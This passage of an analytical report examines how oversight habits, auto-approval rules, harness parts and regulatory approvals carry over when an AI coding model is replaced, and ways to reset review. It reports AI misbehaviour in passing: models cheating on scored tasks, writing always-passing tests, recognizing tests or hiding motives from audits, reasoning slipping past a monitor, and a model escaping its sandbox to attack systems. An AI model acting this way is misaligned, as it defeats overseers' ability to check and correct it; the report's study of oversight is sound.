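An experiment in the same August post is more informative, because the right answer was known. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like the automation complacency in the flight simulator experiments, though people who click quickly would also reach 50 prompts sooner. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose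 than a developer with patient records. Anthropic was also defending a change to its product. *Auto mode*, in which a second model rather than the user reviews each risky action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Many users no longer see permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that let a program such as Python run nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

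Habits carry over to a new model more clearly through these rules than through anyone's attention span. Like the clinic team's auto-approved test command, a rule that allows every Python command still applies when the model is replaced, whatever programs the new one writes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports, 80 of which involved auto-approved actions. Because people file reports when something goes wrong, this count doesn't show how often auto-approval causes trouble.

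Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. The broad rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user switches to another mode.

### Shortcuts experienced developers use

Many developers can no longer realistically read every line of code. One developer quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) went from committing a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. The same paper cites Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that experienced developers control agents mainly by giving instructions, approving plans, and checking that the result works.

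Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers use when they review finished work. Each depends on something about the model that a replacement could change:

| Shortcut | What it takes for granted | How a successor could undermine it (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | The agent follows its plans | It departs from the plan when it meets an obstacle |
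| Treat passing tests as proof | The tests check the right things | It writes tests that always pass |
| Skim the code, explanations and summaries | Mistakes are visible at a glance | Its mistakes are buried in tidy code |
| Trust the agent in unfamiliar areas | It is reliable where the developer can't judge | It is weaker in that programming language |

The developers had reasons for these habits. One described learning what the agent usually gets wrong and what it almost always gets right. That knowledge is valuable, but it is about a particular model. Another developer used an agent from a different team, which probably also chose the model. Someone in that position might not know that the model had been replaced.

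How closely developers reviewed code varied by person and by project. One read and approved every line of serious work, and several checked prototypes much less than code that other systems depended on. In a survey of 21 mostly very experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 11 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones, so at least three held both views.

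Developers who review code carefully can still be careless about permissions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often. After switching models, the clinic team could therefore reread its database code carefully and still give the new model's commands no thought.

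Wu and colleagues also found that the freedom developers gave an agent varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. This suggests that the amount of freedom depends a good deal on a developer's general style, which the developer would bring to the next model. But the researchers surveyed developers at only one point in time, so they didn't follow anyone through a change of model.

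### Context resets that a newer model didn't need

A harness contains habits too, as code and instructions that engineers added to make up for a model's weaknesses. In an unusually clear case described by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long tasks too early as it neared the limit of its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Summarizing the earlier text didn't fix this, so engineers built *context resets*, which cleared the window and started a fresh agent with notes on the work so far. The resets made each run slower, more expensive and more complicated.

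Claude Opus 4.5 had largely lost the tendency, so an engineer removed the resets, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes as "dead weight" by that point. They had become outdated in the same way a review shortcut can, but keeping them would mostly have wasted time and money.

Removing the rest of the harness was harder. The engineer first cut it back drastically, but couldn't match the earlier results or tell which missing part was responsible. The engineer then removed one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the agent no longer needed to divide its work into short stages. The engineer kept a planning step because the agent built less than it should without it.

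A second agent tested the finished program. With Opus 4.6, this check was unnecessary for tasks the model could already do reliably, but it still found gaps on harder ones. In a music program, for example, the recording button switched on and off but recorded nothing. If the engineer had tried only easy tasks, dropping the check completely would have looked safe.

### Old instructions and an old tool format

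Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports a larger cut, made in July 2026. The company removed over 80% of Claude Code's *system prompt* (the standing instructions a harness gives a model before the user's request) for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Under one old rule, Claude was to write almost no comments in code. The rule had helped with older models, which often wrote incorrect comments, but it was wrong for some users, and newer models could judge for themselves.

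Some of the old instructions were meant to prevent worst cases, such as deleting files. A coding test is a weak way to find out whether those are still needed. If a model deleted the wrong file in one task out of a thousand, a test of 500 tasks would have about a 61% chance of showing no wrong deletions (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Anthropic may have run other tests before cutting instructions, but it mentions only coding ones. Its Claude Code postmortem describes a change to the same instructions, a few months earlier, that passed weeks of testing before a wider set of tests found a drop in quality.

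A small study of one person's files also supports removing some old rules. In *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, Aliabadi (2026) repeated the tasks behind five past mistakes by AI agents, with and without the fix for each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the mistake didn't return even without its fix. In the fourth, the agent forgot to update a count in the documentation unless an automatic check stopped it. With only three runs per version, a mistake that still happened 30% of the time would have had a 34% chance of never appearing. Aliabadi cites a study of 1,867 code repositories in which agent instruction files more than tripled in length on average, and older instructions were less likely to be deleted.

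Old parts of a harness can also make a newer model perform worse. In *Better Models* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher describes a problem with Pi, a third-party harness. To edit a file, a model sends Pi a list of replacements, each with the old text and the new text. Older Claude models did this correctly, but Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that don't exist, such as "requireUnique". Pi rejected those requests, and the model had to try again. In one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time.

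The edits themselves were usually right, so the failures mainly led to repeated attempts. In Ronacher's trials, a setting that forces the model to follow the exact format eliminated the failures. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trains its newer models in a harness like Claude Code, which silently repairs such mistakes. On a dashboard that counts rejected requests, the newer model would look much worse than the old one, though its edits might be better.

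### Which stale parts affect safety

These examples weaken any claim that an organization should worry about everything it carries over. What matters is what a part does when it no longer fits:

| Part kept from an older model | Likely cost with a newer model |
|---|---|
| Context resets | Slower and more expensive runs |
| Extra testing of easy tasks | Money, with few faults found |
| Rule against comments in code | Worse documentation for some users |
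| Pi's edit format | Rejected requests and repeated attempts |
| Permission for any Python command | Harmful actions that nobody sees first |

The first four make up for a model's weaknesses or shape its output, and people who pay the bill or wait for the result have a reason to notice them. The broad permission, by contrast, saves effort every day, and its drawback stays hidden until the agent does something harmful. Engineers' success in removing old harness parts is therefore weak evidence that organizations also remove old permissions.

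There is also the opposite risk that a team used to deleting old instructions with each new model may come to see confirmation steps as unnecessary too. Anthropic advises engineers to keep asking what they can stop doing, but also suggests requiring a person's confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. A better model is a good reason to stop dividing its work into stages, but a weaker reason to let it delete patient records without asking, because a mistake there would do so much harm.

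### Data that would separate trust from carry-over

Justified trust and carry-over look the same when a new model is better at everything, because people keep checking lightly and little goes wrong. The difference would show when a new model is worse at one kind of work, because people should soon check that work more closely if their trust follows the evidence, but not if they are carrying over a habit.

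The existing data can't show whether reviewers carry habits from one coding agent to another. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers of agents' code approved 28% in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth. Approvals of human-written code fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Among those who reviewed several agents' work, approval rates for Codex, Copilot and Devin each rose by 9 to 10 percentage points. A habit carried from one agent to another would produce this pattern, but so would improvements in all three agents. The researchers lean toward habit because reviewers also commented less, but they had no measure of code quality and only 75 reviewer-agent pairs for the comparison across agents.

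*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that models have clear release dates, so researchers can compare public code from before and after an upgrade. But public code doesn't include permission prompts. A company such as Anthropic could link each approval to the model that asked for it, the time the user took to answer, and the date of any change to the user's rules. Experts would then have to judge a sample of the requests without knowing which model made them. Giving users the new model on randomly chosen dates would separate its effect from the effect of users' growing experience.

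Researchers could also compare people who start with the successor and people who come to it from the predecessor. Newcomers have no old habits, but they also have less skill, so either could explain a difference in how often the two groups approve requests. A better test would show each person one dangerous request, as in Anthropic's experiment, and measure how many refuse it. If 15% of one group and 10% of the other refused, a study would need about 680 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is only somewhat larger than Anthropic's experiment.

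## Formal rules that let one version's approval cover the next

Regulators and AI companies sometimes deliberately let one version's approval cover the next. A full review of a new version can take months, so a rule may let the developer rely on its assessment of an earlier version if the two are similar enough. Unlike the clinic team's review shortcut, such a rule usually comes with written conditions for when it stops applying. The documents list those conditions, but they include much less information about how often companies use the rules or how often a version that needed a full review gets through without one.

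### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose *systemic risk*, meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that companies can follow to show they comply. According to CSET (2025), a policy research center at Georgetown University, regulators presume that a company following the Code is complying with the Act. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support for the Code, while Meta said it would not sign.

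Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that deals with these risks. A company must normally assess a model fully before putting it on the EU market, but some duties become lighter if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The comparison covers one risk at a time, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, so a model can qualify for one risk and not another.

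To use a model as the reference, the company must have put it through the Code's full assessment, found its risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can skip these steps, so it may become the reference without ever having been assessed under the Code. In either case, the company must know the model well and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

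The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on lightweight tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The company may disregard negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

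If the model qualifies, the company can release it without having independent evaluators test it for that risk, and doesn't have to give such evaluators free access afterward. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can skip the update it otherwise has to send the AI Office every six months for its most capable models. It still has to send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison.

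The second condition limits how often a company can use the rule, because a successor usually scores higher than its predecessor, as the Claude models that Hua studied did on a coding test. A company might argue that better coding doesn't raise the risk of manipulation, for example, but it could hardly argue this about cyberattacks. The rule therefore suits minor updates and smaller, cheaper models better than a new flagship.

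A reference model can lose its status, for example when new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The company then has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it skipped, which is a long time given how often companies replace their models.

Outsiders can't easily count how often companies use this rule, since they don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies. CSET criticizes the Code's limited disclosure more generally for leaving the public little chance to examine what companies do.

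### "Substantial modification" in the AI Act

The AI Act has a separate test for *high-risk systems*, which include software used in sensitive areas such as hiring. A provider must assess such a system before selling it and again after a *substantial modification*. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

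Planned changes therefore don't require a new assessment if the provider described them in its original documentation. This includes changes that a system makes within the documented limits as it keeps learning after release. Unplanned changes don't require a new assessment either if they affect neither the system's compliance nor its purpose.

Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants replaces the language model inside it. If the original assessment covered how the company would choose and test a replacement, that assessment may cover the new model too. If not, the company has to decide whether the switch affects compliance with the Act's requirements on, for example, accuracy or human oversight. The definition contains no numerical limit, such as a maximum fall in accuracy. For most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, the provider also carries out the assessment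 itself. A provider that feels sure a switch is harmless may not run the tests that could show otherwise, although the Act requires it to monitor the system after sale.

### A risk report written to cover later models

Anthropic (2025) tried a similar approach within one company, in a pilot report on *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report focused on Claude Opus 4 and found the risk very low but not negligible. The work took six months and required information from hundreds of people, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a summary of a talk by Bowman (2025), who co-wrote the report.

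Anthropic wanted the conclusion to apply to similar later models without repeating all this work. It listed 13 claims that its argument depended on and gave examples of what would put each one in doubt. Five of them show how varied the conditions were:

| Claim the conclusion depended on | What would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited any model in wide use | Wide use of a newly fine-tuned model, except for a patch that uses under 5% of the earlier model's fine-tuning compute and isn't expected to change its behavior |
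| The audit still works on the new model | Reasoning ability improves on Opus 4 by at least three months' worth of early-2025 progress |
| Progress is gradual | At least five times as much reinforcement learning as the previous covered model, or a comparable jump in pretraining |
| Many people can see how the model behaves | Fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of it in a risky setting |
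| People take part in critical safety work | The model does nearly all of some critical task, and no expert regularly reviews it in depth |

(*Fine-tuning* is the later training that shapes a model's behavior, and *reinforcement learning* is training by reward.)

If one of these things happened, Anthropic would need more evidence before relying on the old conclusion, but that event wouldn't show that the new model was dangerous. Unlike the routines that Levitt and March described, a list like this records some of the reasons along with the conclusion, so people who weren't involved can check whether those reasons still hold.

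Anthropic applied the conditions to three newer models. Opus 4.1 met them after a shorter audit, and for six of the 13 claims, Anthropic's only explanation was that nothing had changed with its release. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not meet the conditions. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both models were better at recognizing tests, an ability the original analysis had not addressed well.

All three models were already out when Anthropic finished the report in October 2025, so the report did not cover the company's newest models even when it was published. It is a good sign that the conditions were strict enough to exclude some models, but this also suggests that a clause like this can't save much work when new models arrive every few months.

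### What the outside reviewers accepted

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low, and believed this would also hold for other models within the report's scope. It commented only briefly on the scope clause.

METR's agreement with Anthropic about Opus 4.1 rested partly on details that Anthropic had removed from the public version, including some about how the two models differed. METR accepted the removal because the details could have helped competitors, and said no other redactions mattered to its assessment. Other readers therefore have to trust Anthropic and METR that the models were similar enough. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models.

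METR had more serious doubts about the evidence that the clause would carry forward. It thought Opus 4 might recognize a test, or conceal a bad motive, without writing down any reasoning about it. The audit would then make the model look safer than it was. METR still considered this unlikely to matter much, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and partly because of experience with earlier models. But if the audit does have this weakness, it will also affect the approval of a later model that qualifies through a shorter version of the same audit.

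The review also shows that an outside evaluator can lead a company to correct its own report. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Under the EU Code, a company can skip independent evaluation of a model that counts as similarly safe, so there may be nobody outside the company to ask such questions.

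### How later reports handled new models

Anthropic then promised a new sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, and in February 2026 it published the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6. The list of conditions stayed much the same, but Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4 as the baseline for future models. Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't use its experience with past models to declare all future ones safe in advance. The argument from past experience works only if the predecessor had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and had shown no significant warning signs while many people were watching it.

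In 2025, the list of conditions Anthropic's argument depended on included that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. The 2026 list omits this condition, and Anthropic expected some other frontier developers to use Opus 4.6. Both reports assess the risk of sabotage at other developers directly, so the change may be harmless. A new assessment is also the right time to revise conditions, but a reader would have to compare the two lists to notice the change.

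The two reports also give some direct evidence that an informal habit outlasted a model. In both, Anthropic wrote that most of its Claude Code users auto-approved code changes and some simple commands. When staff did review a command, a simple attempt to make it look relevant to their request could get past them. The likely reason, according to the 2026 report, is that reviews almost never turned up anything malicious, so people weren't very cautious. In both periods, an AI monitor checked roughly a tenth of code edits and commands for most staff, although Anthropic had changed the model behind the monitor.

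Also in February, Anthropic began publishing company-wide reports, planned for every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), examines Opus 4.6 closely and covers most other models by arguing that they are similar, less capable or less able to do harm given how people use them. Two lightly modified models received their own short assessments. One, trained to refuse fewer requests, scored modestly higher on measures of deception, self-preservation and intent to sabotage, though Anthropic noted that its scores were still within the very low range of recent Anthropic models.

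That standard can drift. It allows the typical model to move toward the worst recent one, and if Anthropic ever accepts a model outside the range, the range widens for the next model. Vaughan saw the same kind of drift at NASA.

The February report was soon out of date again. A footnote in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that the claims under review apply only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so they do not cover Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the next report in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says that it covered an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5.

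In that report Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents in its hacking tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating but wanted to reflect its uncertainty. It also disclosed that a gap in its classifiers, the tools that screen for dangerous content, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic retroactively changed its rating for chemical and biological weapons as a result. Frequent reports are less useful if the people writing them assume that a safeguard is working and nobody checks.

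### Medical devices cleared by comparison

For decades, US regulators have approved some products based on their similarity to earlier ones. Most medium-risk medical devices reach the market through *510(k) clearance*. The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is *substantially equivalent* to one already legally on sale, known as the *predicate*. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

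The FDA can clear a new medical device by comparing it with an earlier one, called the predicate, which the agency may have cleared by comparing it with an even older device. These chains can go back to products sold before 1976, when Congress created the current system, and the FDA can clear a device this way without a clinical trial.

Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the chains of predicates behind AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate with no AI. The AI's task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology. The researchers considered this a safety concern but found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI. The small number of recalls is some reassurance, although a manufacturer can recall a device only after someone notices a fault.

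In 2011, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, examined 510(k) clearance as a whole. It concluded that comparing a device with its predicate generally doesn't establish that the device is safe and effective, because this may never have been established for the predicate. The committee recommended replacing the process, which the FDA still uses, but didn't claim that the devices already on sale were unsafe.

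The FDA can also approve changes before a manufacturer makes them, a power Congress wrote into law in 2022. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, a company might plan to retrain a scan-reading system on images from new scanners, and commit to releasing the new version only if its accuracy stays above a stated level.

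The law limits how far approved changes can build on one another. If a later device uses a device with an approved change plan as its predicate, it must be compared with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the manufacturer has since changed under the plan. Such plans work best when a device has one task and the manufacturer knows what it wants to change. A company replacing a general-purpose language model usually can't list in advance how the new one will behave differently.

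### An audit of scores across model versions

Organizations that choose AI models also carry approvals forward informally, by relying on an older version's scores for truthfulness, fairness or safety. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores still apply to later versions. They gave the same questions, 200 from each of five benchmarks, to 12 open models: three successive generations from each of four families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). They asked each set of questions in three ways and averaged the results. Each family had two version changes, so the five benchmarks produced 40 comparisons between a model's score and its successor's.

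Scores moved by an average of 8.0 percentage points, up or down. In a simulation where the models' true accuracy never changed, chance alone moved scores by an average of 2.2 points. The newer model did worse in 19 of the 40 comparisons. Qwen's third generation scored lower than its second on all five benchmarks, including truthfulness, where it scored 24.7% compared with 51.3%.

A buyer who checked only one benchmark could easily have been misled. In six of the eight version changes, the newer model's published score fell by more than two points on at least one of the five benchmarks. Gemma's third generation gained nearly 35 points on one fairness test but lost 5.5 on truthfulness.

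The researchers caution that all the models were small and that the results may not apply to larger or closed ones. Four of the five benchmarks were modified, and two of those used labels that only approximate what the original test measures. Another selection of 200 questions might have given different scores. Some new generations were also larger than the old ones, so the audit can't show what caused the changes. The researchers describe the simulation as a rough reference, not a test of statistical significance.

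Within those limits, the audit is good evidence against reusing an old score, but weaker evidence against the EU Code or Anthropic's scope clause, because both require at least some new tests on the successor. Those rules carry forward the deeper and more expensive part of the assessment, which Fan and colleagues didn't study.

### Deciding when to reopen an approval

Retesting everything takes a long time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and Anthropic's first sabotage assessment took more than a third of a typical model's life. If every patch needed a full review, a company that found its model giving dangerous advice would have to wait to fix it. Officials who had to approve every small update might also grow careless, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts.

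But a full assessment can be worth the time it takes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) says the pilot led the company to revise its threat models substantially and change some of its training practices. A company that approves a new model because it is similar to the last one gives up the chance to learn such things about the new model.

Small differences can also add up. Suppose a rule lets each version be up to 5% riskier than the one it is compared with. If every version has the same reference, none can be more than 5% riskier than that reference. If each version is compared with the last, the tenth could be 63% riskier than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63) without failing a single comparison. The rules differ in how well they prevent this:

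| Rule | What a new version is compared with | Can small differences add up? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A fully assessed model, or one older than the Code | Probably not, if a model that skipped outside testing can't become a reference |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The Act's requirements and the original purpose | Only while the system still complies |
| Anthropic's 2025 conditions | Opus 4 for reasoning; the previous covered model for amount of training | Yes for training, until another condition applies |
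| 510(k) clearance | Any suitable device legally on sale | Yes |
| FDA change plans | Limits set in the plan | Only within those limits |

The Code doesn't state outright whether a "similarly safe" model can serve as the reference for another. It does require a newer reference model to have completed the full process, which seems meant to prevent long chains of models each approved by reference to the one before.

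A post on the Oxford Business Law Blog in July 2026 proposed that material updates should reopen approval. Such a rule could let minor patches through while preventing a substantially different system from relying on its predecessor's approval, as the Boeing 737 MAX was able to do. Deciding what counts as material is hard. A company knows how much extra training it has done, but even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behavior considerably, as Anthropic acknowledged when it exempted only very small patches. If the rule depends on how much the behavior changed, someone has to test the model first, and the measured change depends on the tests.

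Companies usually compare versions using existing tests, many of which they designed around an older model's faults. The short audit of Opus 4.1 reused several tests from the Opus 4 assessment, which was reasonable because the two models are so closely related. Reusing old tests would be riskier with a model that fails in a new way, as Mythos 5 did when its reasoning got past Anthropic's monitor. Under the Code, companies should also consider differences beyond test scores, but only those they know about or could reasonably foresee.

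Even a sound approval covers only the risks that the developer or regulator examined. If the clinic team's new model passes all these checks, the team still won't know whether the model's test files need closer reading. The team may also not know what changed in the model, a problem called update opacity, because a model's developer can give regulators a detailed account of the changes without giving it to customers.

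## Evidence on ways to reset oversight when a model is replaced

When a model is replaced, the customer has to find out which of its review habits no longer fit, because neither regulators nor the model's developer will tell it. Researchers have tested few methods for doing this on an actual change of AI model, and most of the evidence comes from factories, airports and software companies.

### Acting soon after the switch

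Tyre and Orlikowski (1994), in *Windows of Opportunity*, studied how three manufacturing and service organizations adapted to new technologies. They found that users explored and modified a new tool for a fairly brief period after it arrived. Then their way of using it became routine, often with unsolved problems built in. Later changes came in bursts, after something unexpected happened or a user discovered something new. Earlier researchers had often assumed that improvement was gradual and ongoing. *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, the pair's article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, adds that effort to adapt the technology fell dramatically after the first few months of use.

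This suggests that a team should review its habits in the first weeks with a new model. But replacing a model can take only a one-line code change, which, unlike the arrival of a new machine on a factory floor, may not interrupt anyone's work.

Zellmer-Bruhn (2003), in *Interruptive Events and Team Knowledge Acquisition*, surveyed 90 teams at three companies that made drugs and medical products. Team members reported which of 13 kinds of interruption, such as losing a colleague or getting new tools, had occurred in a particular month, and whether the team had adopted a work practice from outside. On average, 24% of a team's members reported a new practice. That share was about six percentage points higher for each additional kind of interruption.

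In an exploratory analysis, though, the kind of interruption mattered. Teams whose tasks or technology changed did not adopt more new practices, and they seemed to put less effort into looking for them. Teams that held planning sessions or had similar changes of direction looked harder but didn't adopt more either. These are correlations from one month of self-reports, and they concern borrowed practices rather than a team's existing checks. Still, they give little reason to expect a new model to make people rethink anything unless someone sets aside time for it.

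A meeting takes an afternoon and can easily become a formality, as Knight Capital's review of its controls did. If a team asks only whether its checks still run, it will probably be told that they do.

### Anthropic's month-long freeze

In April 2026, Anthropic used many more resources when it stopped all changes to its *training environments* (the sets of automatically scored tasks on which a model practices) and reviewed those environments.

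Anthropic noticed only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on tasks. It then expanded its monitoring with each generation of models, from a handful of automated classifiers to an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026 this wasn't enough, because a person had to rule on each environment the system flagged, and problems arrived faster than anyone could filter or fix them. Anthropic also found that configuration errors had caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning, which the company tries to avoid.

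The freeze lasted about a month. One group of engineers rebuilt the underlying software and wrote a specification that every environment had to meet. The people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process and required staff to recertify every repaired environment before using it in another training run. They flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use, for problems such as broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat.

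That is a high share for environments that were already in use, and suggests that a complete review can find many problems that everyday checks miss. But some of those problems may already have been in the backlog, in which case the freeze gave people time to deal with known problems rather than helping them find new ones. Anthropic has not published a comparable figure for the months afterwards.

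Reviewers also wrongly dismissed some warnings, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened before or after the freeze. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see what effect they would have. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to a greater degree than Anthropic's released models did. This is good evidence that the flaws were worth finding, but not that a freeze is the best way to find them.

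The backlog, rather than a new model, prompted this review. A freeze on new items only helps for long if something else changes too. Suppose 100 items arrive each week and reviewers can handle 80. After 20 weeks, the backlog is 400 items. A four-week freeze clears 320 of them, but the backlog returns to 400 sixteen weeks later. Anthropic's specification was an attempt to change this, because it prevents some mistakes before anyone has to review them.

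### Planting known faults

Airports check whether baggage screeners are still paying attention by occasionally adding a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener misses it, a message appears. Screeners see more threats this way than real baggage would provide, and they get feedback they would otherwise almost never receive.

The best evidence that retraining could counter the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, comes from the laboratory. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues reported that several attempts to make people more willing to report rare targets had failed, but that short retraining periods with frequent targets and full feedback worked. People kept the benefit when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

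Planted faults would also let a team measure how many faults its reviewers catch. In the earlier illustration, managers who assumed an 80% catch rate inferred from 60 caught faults that only 15 had escaped. Suppose someone had planted another 50 faults typical of the successor, and reviewers had caught 15 of them. That 30% catch rate implies about 200 faulty changes, of which 140 escaped. The estimate is rough, because the true catch rate could plausibly be from 19% to 44%. But even a 44% rate would mean about 76 escapes, five times the managers' estimate.

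However, the planted faults have to resemble the new model's. If someone had planted 50 of the predecessor's time-zone errors, reviewers might have caught 40, and the managers would have become more confident in their 80% figure. One set of requirements for airport systems calls for a library of at least 1,000 images, with at least 100 replaced each year. At that minimum rate, replacing the whole library takes ten years, far longer than a typical model stays in use.

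Reviewers may also learn to recognize signs that a fault was planted instead of learning to find real faults. Screeners who rated a representative sample of airport X-ray images with fake threats inserted found visible artifacts in 24% and unrealistic scenarios in 26%. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that artificial-looking images could undermine the method. With code, someone also has to write each fault and make sure it never reaches the product.

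Planting works for permissions too, as Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command showed.

### Running both models and releasing in stages

A team can give the old and new models the same tasks and use only the old model's work until the team has compared their results. If the models are agents, each needs its own copy of the system, or they will edit the same files.

The closest experimental support is Solomon's finding that people were best at judging an update after watching both versions in the cases where their scores differed most. No published study appears to have measured whether such a comparison changes how a team reviews a language model's work. Badagi and colleagues advise companies to repeat their evaluations after every change of model, and treat one passing run as weak evidence compared with good results over several weeks. They also point out that an agent can reach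 a correct answer through faulty steps. Developers should therefore compare the commands the two models ran and the files they touched, as well as the finished changes.

To compare the two models, the team has to pay for both and spend time reading the results, and it will still miss rare faults. A comparison on 100 tasks has an 87% chance of including a fault that occurs in 2% of tasks, but only an 18% chance if the fault occurs in 0.2%. The old model also has to be available, and Kim estimates that it usually isn't by the time developers switch. A team that saved the old model's outputs could still compare them with the new model's. The comparison becomes an empty habit if the team reruns the same 100 tasks at every switch, especially if it chose them because an earlier model did badly on them.

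Staged release means giving the successor a small share of the real work first. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, analyzed more than a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. In its *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had better results than firms with longer release cycles. This supports making changes in small pieces, but the FCA didn't study whether firms released each change to a few users first.

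Staged releases limit damage from faults that quickly become obvious, as they probably would have at CrowdStrike, but they help less with hidden faults. Suppose the clinic team gives the successor a tenth of its work, so it writes 20 test files a week, and one of them checks nothing. Developers who still open one file in fifty will need about a year to find a bad one. By then, about 50 bad files will have gone into the product, as many as a full release would have let in before the first was found. But the developers could read all 20 files each week, and they would then find about one bad file a week. A small first stage helps mainly by making careful reading practical, so a team that skims the files and moves on after two weeks gets little from the delay.

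Changing one thing at a time also helps, as an Anthropic engineer learned when removing parts of a harness. If a team switches models and loosens permissions on the same day, it won't know which change caused a problem.

### Expiry dates for permissions and alerts

When a permission expires automatically, nobody has to remember to revoke it. Software operations already use expiry for the security certificates that prove a website's identity. Browsers stop accepting a certificate after its end date, so its owner has to renew it.

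A permission for an AI agent could also have an end date, or the team could tie it to the model's name so that editing the name to switch models ends the permission. Similarly, a substantial modification can end an approval under the EU's AI Act. In a related step in 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. It didn't report how the change affected people's work, and there seem to be no published measurements of whether expiry makes people reconsider a permission.

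Many website owners renew their certificates automatically, which prevents outages but involves no review. Similarly, if a developer can renew 30 permissions with one click, the team will probably keep all 30 without reconsidering them.

An outdated alert, unlike an outdated permission, should stay on and remind someone to recalculate its threshold. People notice when a permission expires because the agent has to ask again, but an expired alert just stops going off, which looks as if nothing is wrong. Operations teams often delete alerts that rarely go off, to reduce noise, but after a model switch this could remove the one that covers the new model's faults.

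### Asking a board to approve the switch

An organization could also require senior approval for each new model. Many organizations already have a *change advisory board*, which reviews proposed changes to important software.

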